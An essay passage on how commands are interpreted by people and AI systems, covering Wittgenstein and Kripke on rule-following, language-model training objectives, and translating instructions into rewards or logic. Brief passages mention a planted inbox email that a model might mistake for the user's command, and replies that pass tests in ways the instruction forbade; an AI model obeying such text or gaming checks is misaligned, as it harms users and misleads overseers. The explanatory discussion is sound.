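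That may be so, but the figures are weak evidence for it. Respondents to the 2022 survey answered a direct question about whether text-only models could understand, while those in the later survey could mark on a list what they thought was missing. Someone who left "understanding" unmarked may have been unsure or may not have wanted to commit. On the same list, 47% of respondents did not mark embodiment as lacking, although ChatGPT plainly has no body. Højer and colleagues also let respondents use their own notion of language understanding, so two people who gave the same answer may have meant different things. All of them were judging the systems they knew at the turn of 2025.

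## What makes one way of carrying out a command the right way

A command covers far more situations than the person giving it has thought about, and it isn't obvious what makes one response to a new situation correct and another a mistake. This is an old puzzle about rules, and it makes human understanding look less settled than it does in most of the arguments so far, where it is the standard for judging machines.

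### The pupil who adds two

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write out series of numbers on command. At the order "+1" he writes the natural numbers, and his teacher has tested him on such orders up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at how he began. The pupil doesn't see the problem. He points at the series and says, "But I went on in the same way."

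Repeating the examples won't help, because the pupil agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 until the series reaches 1000, then 4 until it reaches 2000, with the step growing by 2 again after every further thousand. The pupil is like someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

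The teacher will want to say that the right step is the one he meant, and in an ordinary sense he did mean the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But he probably never thought of that step, and he can't have thought of all the infinitely many others. Wittgenstein accepts that the teacher would have said "1002" if asked. He compares this to a man's claim that he would have jumped into the water if somebody had fallen in. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't describe a thought the man had at the time.

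*Rule Following*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, lists orders, requests and intentions among Wittgenstein's examples of rules. Wittgenstein compares following a rule to obeying an order. He says that people learn to react to an order in a particular way, then asks who is right if two people with the same training react differently. A manager who asks for a clear Friday afternoon, forgetting her doctor's appointment, is in the teacher's position because her order also covers a case she hadn't thought of.

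### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with his example. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

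x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. For 20 and 30, for example, both give 50. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so the sceptic says that if you want to use "plus" as you always have, you should answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57.

Kripke calls this suggestion crazy, but he thinks that if it is false, some fact must make it false. The sceptic lets you remember everything you have ever done and thought, and argues that even this complete record contains nothing that made your word mean plus rather than quus. If that is true of your past words, it is also true of your present ones, and nobody means anything by any word. Kripke found this conclusion intolerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* add that he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck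 him, without endorsing it.

The same argument applies to commands. Suppose an assistant has cleared forty Friday afternoons by moving the meetings and keeping the medical appointments. Her record fits what the manager wanted, but it fits equally well with an order to do this until the end of December and delete everything from January onwards.

### Looking for the fact that settles it

Even if you learned a general instruction for adding, not just a list of sums, the sceptic can question what its words meant. If the instruction was to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result, the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count", since you may only ever have counted small heaps. If you explain "count" with another instruction, the sceptic can ask about the words in that one, and so on without end. Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it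 interprets". Longer instructions still help in practice. If the manager adds "keep anything medical", she will prevent some mistakes, but only because the assistant already knows roughly how to take "medical".

Another reply appeals to dispositions, meaning what you would do in cases that haven't come up. On this view, you meant addition because you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. But dispositions alone can't distinguish a mistake from a different rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who systematically gets sums wrong because she doesn't carry the one, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and does it badly. But if her dispositions determine what she means, then she means a function without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. Similarly, if an agent told to "keep anything medical" always deletes physiotherapy sessions,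 its dispositions alone can't show whether it is misapplying that rule or correctly applying a narrower one.

Jared Warren has tried to repair the theory by counting only the answers people reliably give in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed rather than drunk or exhausted. That excludes many mistakes, but a clear-headed person could still mean some quus-like function and give the ordinary sum by mistake. To exclude this case, it seems Warren would have to add that people in normal conditions mean addition, which is what he set out to explain.

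A person's dispositions also don't cover every number. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying, so a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything a person is disposed to say. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there intact, and that people might have similar dispositions about numbers they could never take in. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would need no new properties to break there, while a person might need a brain the size of the universe to do these sums. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion.

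Even a complete list of a person's dispositions would only let us predict how she *will* answer. Kripke thought that what she means by a word must determine how she *should* answer, and many philosophers have since debated whether meaning is normative in this way.

David Lewis proposed a simpler answer, that someone who keeps adding when the numbers get big really is going on in the same way, and someone who quadds isn't. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", since its definition switches from one case to another. This is close to what most people want to say to the pupil. But the pupil also claims to be doing the same thing, so Lewis needs an objective sense in which one continuation is more uniform. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis's answer is also odd as an account of how you know what you mean, since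 you don't look over your past sums and pick the simplest hypothesis that fits them.

### Agreement with other people

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual and instead describes when people are entitled to say that someone means addition. They may say it of Jones if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. Knowing this about someone is useful, for example when buying five apples from a grocer. Under the same conditions, people can treat Smith as someone who makes mistakes and the pupil past 1000 as someone who isn't following the order.

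But agreement doesn't defeat the sceptic. A whole community has still done only finitely many sums, so a function that differs from addition only for numbers larger than any in those sums fits everyone's record. And "say that Jones means addition when he agrees with us" is itself a rule that people have to apply to new cases.

Wittgenstein seems to have thought that the puzzle rests on a mistake. If every application of a rule needed an interpretation, any action could count as obeying it, and there would be no difference between obeying and disobeying. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show this grasp by obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. A traveller goes by a signpost only where there is a regular custom of using signposts. Similarly, Wittgenstein denies that there could have been just one occasion in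 history on which someone gave or understood an order.

John McDowell defends this reading, and holds that the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can apply to anything. Alexander Miller develops the view further. He treats it as a basic fact about Jones that he intends to add and not to quadd, and thinks this fact can't be explained in simpler terms. But he also thinks human nature all but guarantees that people with the usual training will come to have such intentions. Readers who wanted an explanation of meaning may feel that this stops too early, but it fits how people teach. According to Wittgenstein, a teacher gives examples and then guides the pupil with agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. The teacher has no deeper explanation to hold back, and when his own reasons run out he carries on without them.

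### Examples and built-in tendencies

A program that learns from examples faces a version of the pupil's problem. Suppose the examples are the first five terms of a series: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The formula 2n fits them. So does

2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

for any number c, because the added part is zero whenever n is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. With c = 0 the next term is 12. With c = 1/120 it is 13, and the one after that is 20. Giving a sixth example would rule out that value of c, but adding another bracket, (n − 6), would produce a new family of rivals. No finite set of examples can exclude them all.

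A learner will still continue in some particular way, which depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the examples equally well. A neural network's bias comes from its design, the format of the data and the training procedure. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that a language model's training data is like the finite record of past use in Kripke's argument. They reviewed six ways of giving models better biases for arithmetic. Many helped with longer numbers, some a lot, but accuracy still collapsed when the numbers grew longer still.

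They also gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. At five digits, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models at this task, got 90 of 100 sums right, but wrote a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of those. So it usually reached the right total without properly carrying out the instruction. Its accuracy fell to 39% at 35 digits.

Barman and colleagues take this sort of collapse as a sign that models haven't mastered the rule. That seems plausible for the models they tested, which are modest by current standards, but the case of Smith shows why it doesn't follow from wrong answers alone. People also make more mistakes in longer sums, and we don't conclude that they meant quus. If the models had got every sum right, Kripke's sceptic could still have proposed a function that differs from addition beyond 35 digits. The experiment can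 show how far we can rely on a model's behaviour, which is easier to establish than what the model means by "plus".

### Whether people are born to follow instructions

If examples work because of people's tendencies, it matters where those tendencies come from. In *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, Kumar (2026) suggests that evolution gave humans a bias towards treating language as a guide to action. Kumar compares this bias to instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on many sample instructions and responses.

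The paper reviews earlier findings and contains no new data. People can often do an unfamiliar task correctly on the first attempt after hearing or reading instructions, while macaques may need many trials to learn which response goes with which stimulus. Kanzi, a bonobo, could carry out dozens of simple English commands about as well as a toddler. In an experiment by Horner and Whiten, children copied an adult's arbitrary actions along with the useful ones, while chimpanzees skipped the irrelevant steps and went for the goal. Dogs reliably choose the object a person points at, and dog puppies do this better than wolf pups of similar age. Chimpanzees often do no better than chance without extensive training.

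The findings on dogs are the most relevant to Wittgenstein's example of the pointing hand, because they suggest that the reaction he describes as natural for us varies between species and that domestication can produce it. The other findings are weaker support for a bias specific to instructions. Humans differ from macaques in language, memory and much else, any of which could help with a new task. Copying a demonstration is also different from obeying a command. The chimpanzees arguably identified the purpose of what they saw better than the children did, and an assistant who copied like the children might repeat steps that her manager never wanted.

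Kumar proposes tests that could separate some of these explanations. One would briefly disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex while people receive instructions, to see whether this impairs their performance on new tasks more than on familiar ones. Another would give matched new tasks to people and instruction-tuned models and look for differences. But even if the hypothesis is true, it explains why people are ready to act on "+2", not why nearly all of them write 1002. To agree on that answer, they also need to share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again.

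### Whether a language model shares in the practice

Philosophers have cited Wittgenstein on both sides of the argument over whether language models understand. Early in the *Philosophical Investigations*, he describes a builder who calls "Slab!" and an assistant who brings one, and he asks whether acting on the call in the right way already counts as understanding it. If it does, an agent that reliably moves the right meetings when a manager asks seems to have a good claim to understand the manager. But Wittgenstein also says that the assistant's training is part of what makes this understanding. He points out that a brake lever is a brake lever only when it is connected to the rest of the mechanism, and the agent may lack the connections that understanding requires.

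Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a machine can produce the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a position in a practice where others can challenge you, ask for your reasons and hold you responsible for the consequences. In a conversation with a language model, only the people have such a position. They decide whether the model's output is correct, and they answer for what happens when someone relies on it. In Fenoglio's view, better performance could not give a machine this position, but the paper leaves open whether future institutions could.

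Fenoglio also surveys philosophers with related views. Mollema accepts that language models are language users in a functional sense but resists attributing psychological states to them. O'Connor thinks behaviour alone can't settle whether they are fellow participants in our language. Other researchers have found that models interacting with one another develop shared conventions. Fenoglio replies that these conventions count as norms only once people treat them as norms. This follows from the paper's definition of a norm, not from the experiments.

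Fenoglio is probably right about responsibility. If the agent deletes the wrong appointment, the manager can't hold it responsible as she could a human assistant. But responsibility seems more relevant to accepting a command, which involves taking on a commitment, than to understanding it. Small children learn to count and to follow "+1" well before anyone holds them responsible for their sums.

Barman and colleagues draw a narrower contrast between a speaker, whom other people continue to correct, and a model in a test, which faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of judgments about a set list of cases. The contrast describes testing well but everyday use less well. The manager can tell the agent that physiotherapy counts as medical, and the agent can put the session back. Developers can later train on such corrections, much as Wittgenstein's teacher uses agreement and rejection. Unless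 they do, or the agent keeps a note, the agent may repeat the mistake in the next conversation.

A model can share in much of human practice because its training text records how people followed instructions in an enormous number of cases, including many in which someone corrected someone else. Its later training adds people's judgments of its own answers. It can therefore follow an instruction as people do without having the tendencies that led them to follow it that way. This makes little difference when continuing "+2" past 1000, because people have written 1002 after 1000 many times. It makes more difference in cases its training barely covers, where the model's own biases determine the result and may not match ours.

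The human advantage is easier to defend as a set of shared tendencies than as a private grasp of the rule, which Kripke's sceptic would threaten as much as anything a machine has. Those tendencies give the manager a good reason to trust a human assistant with cases that neither of them has considered. An assistant who has never seen a jury summons in a calendar will almost certainly leave it there. An AI agent may well do the same, but its training text probably includes hundreds of discussions of jury duty. Testing whether it extends the manager's command as a person would requires a calendar entry that its training text hardly mentions.

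## How an instruction is turned into mathematics

A computer can act on the manager's sentence only after it is turned into numbers, which can happen in two quite different ways. In most current systems, the sentence is an input to an already trained network, which calculates a reply from it. In some other systems, mostly in robotics, a person or a program rewrites the command as a quantity or a logical condition. Other software then searches for actions that increase the quantity or satisfy the condition, so the command becomes the objective. The claim that an AI system "maximizes whatever you tell it to" describes this second kind of system, but the assistants most people use are of the first kind.

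### From words to vectors

Before a language model receives the manager's request, software puts it into a fixed format called a chat template. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the template traditionally gives each message one of three roles. The system message holds instructions and background from whoever set the model up, user messages come from the person typing, and assistant messages are the model's replies. Special markers show where each message starts and ends. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes its reply from there.

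The system message can include the date, which an agent needs to work out which Friday the manager means. The roles are the closest thing in this format to Searle's distinction between the general and the private. An email in the manager's inbox that reads "Cancel everything on Friday" also reaches the model as text, and only its position and the markers around it show that it isn't from her. But the template doesn't separate commands from statements. "Clear my Friday afternoon" and "I need to finish the report" sit between the same two markers, and the model has to infer their different directions of fit from the wording.

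A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be a single token but more often becomes "learn" and "-ing". The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 is a numbered list of about 128,000 tokens. The model receives each token as its number in this list, and the number itself doesn't indicate what the token means.

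The network replaces each number with a vector, which it then updates layer by layer, mainly through an operation called attention:

Attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network computes three further vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value, which are collected in the tables Q, K and V. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and divides the results by √d, where d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns these results into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network link the pronoun "it" to "the class".

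In models that generate text, this information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector for "Clear" is therefore the same whether the next words are "my Friday afternoon" or "this invoice for payment". The network can determine that "clear" means "empty" only at later positions in the sentence. So the command is represented by a vector for every token at every layer, rather than a single vector.

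### From vectors to a reply

From the vector at the last position, the network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x; θ) = π(y₁ | x; θ) × π(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁; θ)

Here x is everything the model has received, including the manager's request, y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the reply, and θ stands for the network's weights. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. The software often draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same command can lead to different replies.

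Some of an agent's tokens form a request to other software, for example to move a calendar entry to Monday at ten. That software makes the change and returns a result, which becomes part of x. When the agent turns to the second meeting, x contains both the manager's request and the result of moving the first meeting.

The vertical bar in the formula means "given", so the command is a condition on which the probability depends. The model doesn't maximize the command, or anything derived from it, while answering. An actuary who calculates the probability of an accident, given that the driver is twenty, uses the driver's age as an input and doesn't try to change it. Similarly, no step in the model's calculation measures how empty the afternoon is and adjusts the output to make it emptier. If the agent frees the afternoon, it does so because training produced weights that make suitable actions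 probable after words like hers. This describes only the calculation, and it would repeat the redescription fallacy to conclude that the trained network can't contain anything like a goal.

Some systems are a partial exception because they generate several answers in parallel and use a separate scoring model to choose one. Lambert says this technique was still uncommon in openly documented recipes in 2026. Such a system does maximize something while it answers, but only the score that the scoring model assigns.

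### Training on text and on examples

An instruction has a different part in each stage of the training that set these weights. In the first, called pretraining, developers adjust the weights to reduce this quantity over N documents:

loss(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log π(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁; θ)

The inner sum runs over the tokens of document i and the outer sum over the documents. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.61, so the tokens the model considered least likely add the most. Commands are treated like any other text. When a character in a novel gives an order, the model has to predict the words of the order and then the words that describe what the characters do next.

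A model at this stage has therefore learned what tends to follow a request in written text, which is often not an answer. In Lambert's example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if the text were a list of quiz questions.

The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect pairs of a request x and a good reply y, and minimize the average of −log π(y | x; θ) over them. This is the same loss as before, but developers usually leave the request's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce replies and not to predict what people will ask. During this training, the right response to an instruction is whatever reply it is paired with. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early example from 2022, used about 10,000 such pairs, written mainly by people. The more recent open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them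 written by other language models, so a model may be learning to imitate another model's reading of an instruction.

Zeng and colleagues point out that minimizing this loss amounts to matching the expert's whole distribution of replies. Suppose that 70 out of 100 demonstrators, asked to clear an afternoon, would move the meetings and 30 would delete them. The loss is lowest for a model that moves them with probability 0.7 and deletes them with probability 0.3. The formula has no term that marks the 30 as mistaken, just as dispositional theories of meaning had no way to identify the mistakes in Smith's sums.

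### Training on what people prefer

It is easier to say which of two replies is better than to write a good one, and developers use such comparisons in the next stage. A rater sees a request with two replies and picks one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a modified language model, to give each reply a number r, using a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

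Suppose three replies to the Friday request have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The formula predicts raters will prefer the second to the first about 73% of the time, and the third to the second about 88% of the time. Only the differences matter, so rewards of 100, 101 and 103 would give the same predictions. Training minimizes −log P for the choices raters made. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same method for another kind of generative model, describes the result as a reward model whose predicted win rates match the human ones.

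This step discards a lot of information. If a reply beats another three times in four, the gap between their rewards is about 1.1, whether every rater was unsure or three quarters were certain it was better and the rest were equally certain it was worse. Some early projects asked raters *how much* better a reply was, on an eight-point scale, but still reduced the answer to a win or loss for training. As Lambert notes, the winning reply is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

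Raters also often judge replies to requests that other people wrote. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether people should rate replies to their own requests, since they may favour replies that flatter them. But a rater who didn't write "clear my Friday afternoon" has only the words, as the model does, and must guess the intent.

Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards. In this setting they call the model a policy, meaning a rule that says what a system does in each situation. They adjust it to maximize

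E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over the requests in the training set and the model's replies to them. The second is a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, the model as it was at the start of this stage. The drift D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's replies, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a measurable proxy for what they want, and optimizing too hard for its scores can produce a model whose replies score high but are poor.

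If we could list every possible reply to a request, the best policy would have a simple form. Its probability for each reply is the starting probability times exp(r/β), divided by whatever total makes the results add up to 1. Here is the calculation for the three replies to the Friday request, with invented starting probabilities and β = 1:

| What the agent does | Starting probability | Reward | Start × exp(reward) | Final probability |
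|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes all three entries | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Moves the meetings, deletes the medical appointment | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Moves the meetings, tells the colleagues, keeps the appointment | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.59 |

The reply that was least likely at the start is now the most likely, but the agent still deletes the medical appointment about 41% of the time. The mixture in the table is the best policy, with an average reward of about 2.00 and a drift of 0.77, for a total of 1.23. Always giving the third reply would bring a reward of 3 but a drift of log 10, or about 2.30, for a total of 0.70. Leaving the model unchanged gives 0.60. With β = 0.5 the third reply's probability would be 93%, and with β = 3 only 21%. A reply with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero however high its reward, which is one reason the earlier stages matter so much.

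In practice nobody can list every reply, so developers approximate. They have the model generate replies, score them with the reward model, and nudge the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model by running the formula backwards. For any two replies to the same request, the difference in reward equals

β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

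The logarithms for the third and second replies in the table are 1.77 and −0.23, and their difference is 2, which equals 3 − 1. Developers can therefore use the model's probabilities in place of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula and train the model directly on the raters' choices.

In all of these formulas, "better" means what raters tended to prefer, averaged over a large collection of requests. The manager was probably not among the raters, and her request was probably not in the collection. Her agent handles her request using weights that did well on other people's requests, and the reward model usually plays no part after training. So even if the agent learned only to please raters, it would not be maximizing a mathematical version of *her* command, because nobody wrote one.

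### Rewards from automatic checks

For some instructions, a program can check the result without human judgment. It can compare a maths answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a reply typically earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. Checks can also cover the form of a reply. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters, but not the quality of the poem.

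In one common version of this method, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the training software compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 out of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing attempt has about −0.58. The training software makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the task. Many developers therefore keep only tasks the model initially solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

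The words of an instruction such as "fix the bug in this function" are still the condition x, but the reward depends on a test file that someone wrote separately. Training treats every reply that passes the tests as equally good, including one that passes in a way the instruction ruled out. Because such checks are harder to exploit than a reward model, many developers have dropped the penalty for drifting, which lets the model move further from its starting point. They often add small rewards or penalties for things the instruction didn't mention, such as keeping to a set format, switching languages midway, or running on too long.

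A developer could build practice calendars and check automatically whether the right entries had moved. The check could confirm that a medical appointment was still in place, but only if the developer had thought to label it as one. It would be much harder to check automatically whether the message to a colleague was tactful, so raters would probably still have to judge that.

Developers combine these stages in varying orders, so a finished model has several training objectives. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model first on worked examples, then with automatic checks on reasoning problems, then on about 800,000 selected examples, and then with a mixture of checks and preferences. Some more recent recipes split the work between specialist models and then train a single model to take over their skills. Lambert reports that the recipe for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, used nine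 specialists.

### Writing the command as a reward

When the command itself becomes the objective, someone has to translate it into mathematics. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three specifications that may differ. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, such as a robot moving a mug to another spot within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer writes, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does. In this example, the formula replaces "without breaking anything" with keeping a distance from other objects, which is easier to measure but not the same.

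Engineers used to write such formulas by hand. In 2023, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had a language model, GPT-4, write them instead. Given the command "Make robot dog stand up on two feet", the model first filled in a template describing the motion. The torso should tilt up by 90 degrees with its centre 0.7 metres high, and the front feet should also be 0.7 metres off the ground. It then turned this description into code that set the parameters of a reward of the form

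R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ × nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

where s is the state of the robot and a its action. Each rᵢ is the gap between some measurement and its target ψᵢ, the function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty, and wᵢ says how much that penalty matters. With a squared penalty, a torso at 0.5 metres instead of 0.7 would cost 0.04 times its weight. A separate controller then looked for movements that made R as large as possible, replanning at every step.

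The command didn't specify a torso height of 0.7 metres or the choice of the back feet over the front ones. GPT-4 supplied both, presumably from what it had learned about dogs and standing. The controller never received the words, so it would have worked towards a height of 0.07 metres in the same way if GPT-4 had misplaced the decimal point. The method reliably completed 90% of 17 tasks, mostly short physical ones for two simulated robots, compared with 50% for a system that had to combine ready-made skills. The user could also watch the result and ask for changes to correct a bad translation.

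People correcting a robot rarely speak that neatly. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned remarks from people who had just watched a simulated robot arm into new rewards. One remark was "no, get it to the center." The robot had already been trying to push a ball to the centre of a target, so "no" rejected the attempt and not the goal. "It" meant the ball, "get" meant push, and an earlier request that the robot start further back still applied, though the speaker hadn't repeated it. One language model call interpreted the remark and restated the goal, a second broke the goal into stages, and a third wrote the code. Another viewer said, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The resulting code deducted 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed was above 0.02. The deduction was the same for a speed just over the limit as for one ten times higher, which is probably not what the viewer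 had in mind, though it may well have been good enough.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the system on 116 such remarks. The trained robots succeeded at the goal in their reward code 87% of the time. Human satisfaction was 86%, and robotics experts who read the reward code rated its match with the original remark at 78%. The success rate is weak evidence of understanding, because a robot can succeed at the wrong goal. A version of the system without the first step seemed to have a higher success rate, since it often barely changed the old reward, which the robot could already earn. The satisfaction figure is more relevant but somewhat inflated, because the viewers chose their favourite from several trained robots each time and so did part of the translation themselves.

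### Writing the command in logic

A command can also become a condition that is either met or not. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means p is true at every step, and F p means p is true at some step. "Reach the red square, and never touch a triangle" becomes F red ∧ G ¬triangle, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a related device called a reward machine. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them when certain conditions become true, giving a reward on some of the moves. For the task "go to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one", the machine needs a state for each stage, and it gives a reward of 1 when the last stage is complete. The states keep track of the order, which a reward based only on the agent's current position couldn't do.

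The conditions are made up of yes-or-no propositions such as "the red box is lifted". Li and colleagues trained a network to decide from the robot's measurements whether each proposition is true, using 350 labelled recordings of a simulated robot arm. In each recording, the arm handled at most one of three boxes. The robot still learned to pick up all three in a set order, succeeding in every test run, because the researchers could combine propositions that it had learned separately. On a second task, finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer, it scored 0.61 out of 1 on average. Systems trained to learn whole tasks from the same recordings scored zero on both.

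To guide learning, the method also estimates how close the agent is to meeting each condition. For "p and q", it uses the smaller of the two estimates, which can be misleading. An agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so the method estimates that it is close to a red triangle even if there isn't one nearby. Li and colleagues accept some error so that they can combine a few learned pieces into very many tasks.

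Their results mostly concern the step from formula to behaviour. The researchers specified the robot's tasks directly as reward machines. They tested translation from ordinary language only on simpler tasks in a grid world, where OpenAI's o3 model could translate the instructions without special training. They also say that the formula is unambiguous only if its propositions are. Whether a box that a robot has tilted onto one edge counts as "lifted" depends on how someone labelled the recordings. Kripke's sceptic raised the same problem when he asked what you had meant by "count".

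### The Friday command, translated twice

Suppose we now want to make the manager's command the objective. One candidate reward, calculated when the agent has finished, is

R = −5e − 3d − 2u − 20m

where e is the number of entries left on Friday afternoon, d is the number of meetings deleted without a new time, and u is the number of colleagues whose meeting changed and who heard nothing. The last variable, m, is 1 if the agent has changed the medical appointment and 0 if it hasn't. With one colleague in each meeting, four possible outcomes score as follows, first with the weight of 20 on the medical appointment and then with a weight of 3:

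| Outcome | Weight 20 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | −15 | −15 |
| It deletes all three entries and tells nobody | −30 | −13 |
| It moves both meetings, tells both colleagues, deletes the medical appointment | −20 | −3 |
| It moves both meetings, tells both colleagues, keeps the medical appointment | −5 | −5 |

The best outcome is the one the manager would want if the weight is 20, but if it is 3, deleting the medical appointment scores better, because keeping it brings a penalty of 5 for an afternoon that isn't empty. The manager never gave a number for how much she cares about seeing her doctor, and she would probably find it strange to be asked for one.

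A logical version avoids the weights:

G k ∧ F G (f ∧ b ∧ i)

Here k means that the medical appointment is at its original time, f that no other entry falls on Friday afternoon, b that both meetings have new times, and i that both colleagues have been informed. The combination F G means "from some step onwards, always". So the appointment must never move, whatever is gained elsewhere, and the other three conditions must eventually all hold and continue to hold. Moving only one of the two meetings earns no partial credit, and if the clinic cancels, nothing the agent does afterwards can satisfy the formula. The formula also has no deadline, so an agent that moved both meetings on Saturday would still satisfy it.

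Whoever wrote these two translations had to settle a good many things that the manager didn't mention:

- when the afternoon starts, and whether a meeting from 11:30 to 12:30 is part of it
- which entries are fixed, and whether that includes physiotherapy or a school concert
- whether an unanswered email counts as informing someone
- which new times are acceptable, since both versions treat Monday at ten and Sunday at three in the morning alike
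- whether to keep the call with the colleague who has the figures for the report
- whether the agent may write to people outside the company on her behalf, which is a question of authorization and appears in neither version
- what to do about the report, which was the purpose of the whole request and which both versions leave out

A longer formula could cover every item on this list, though whether a reward can express everything a person might want is a separate question with some formal answers. Writing it would take a translator who already knew what the manager was likely to want. In recent systems the translator is usually a language model, which receives her command as tokens. The optimizer, the software that then maximizes the reward, does not need to understand the command. If the agent deletes her appointment, the fault may lie in a weight of 3 that the translator chose, and an investigator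 who examined only the optimizer would find it working correctly.

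## What the mathematics can leave out: formal results

A more careful translator would have given the medical appointment a weight higher than 3. But some commands can't be written as a reward of the usual form, however careful the translator is, and a small error in a reward can do disproportionate damage. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to increase a reward, have proved several theorems about both problems.

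The theorems share a setting, the Markov decision process. An agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A Markov reward also depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent maximizes its expected total reward, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

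### Commands that depend on what came before

Suppose a delivery robot has to pass two junctions, and its owner says, "Take the same turn at both, left or right." The roads rejoin after the first junction, so the robot reaches the second whichever way it turned. Its state there is just "at the second junction". Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and b_L and b_R the rewards at the second. The four possible routes earn these totals:

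| Route | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Left, left | a_L + γb_L |
| Right, right | a_R + γb_R |
| Left, right | a_L + γb_R |
| Right, left | a_R + γb_L |

The totals for the two uniform routes add up to a_L + a_R + γb_L + γb_R, as do those for the two mixed routes. If both uniform routes earn the highest possible total, V, then the mixed routes' totals add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both must equal V. Any reward that makes both uniform routes best therefore makes the mixed routes best as well. Letting one uniform route earn slightly more than the other doesn't help, because the two pairs have the same average, so the uniform routes can't both beat both mixed routes.

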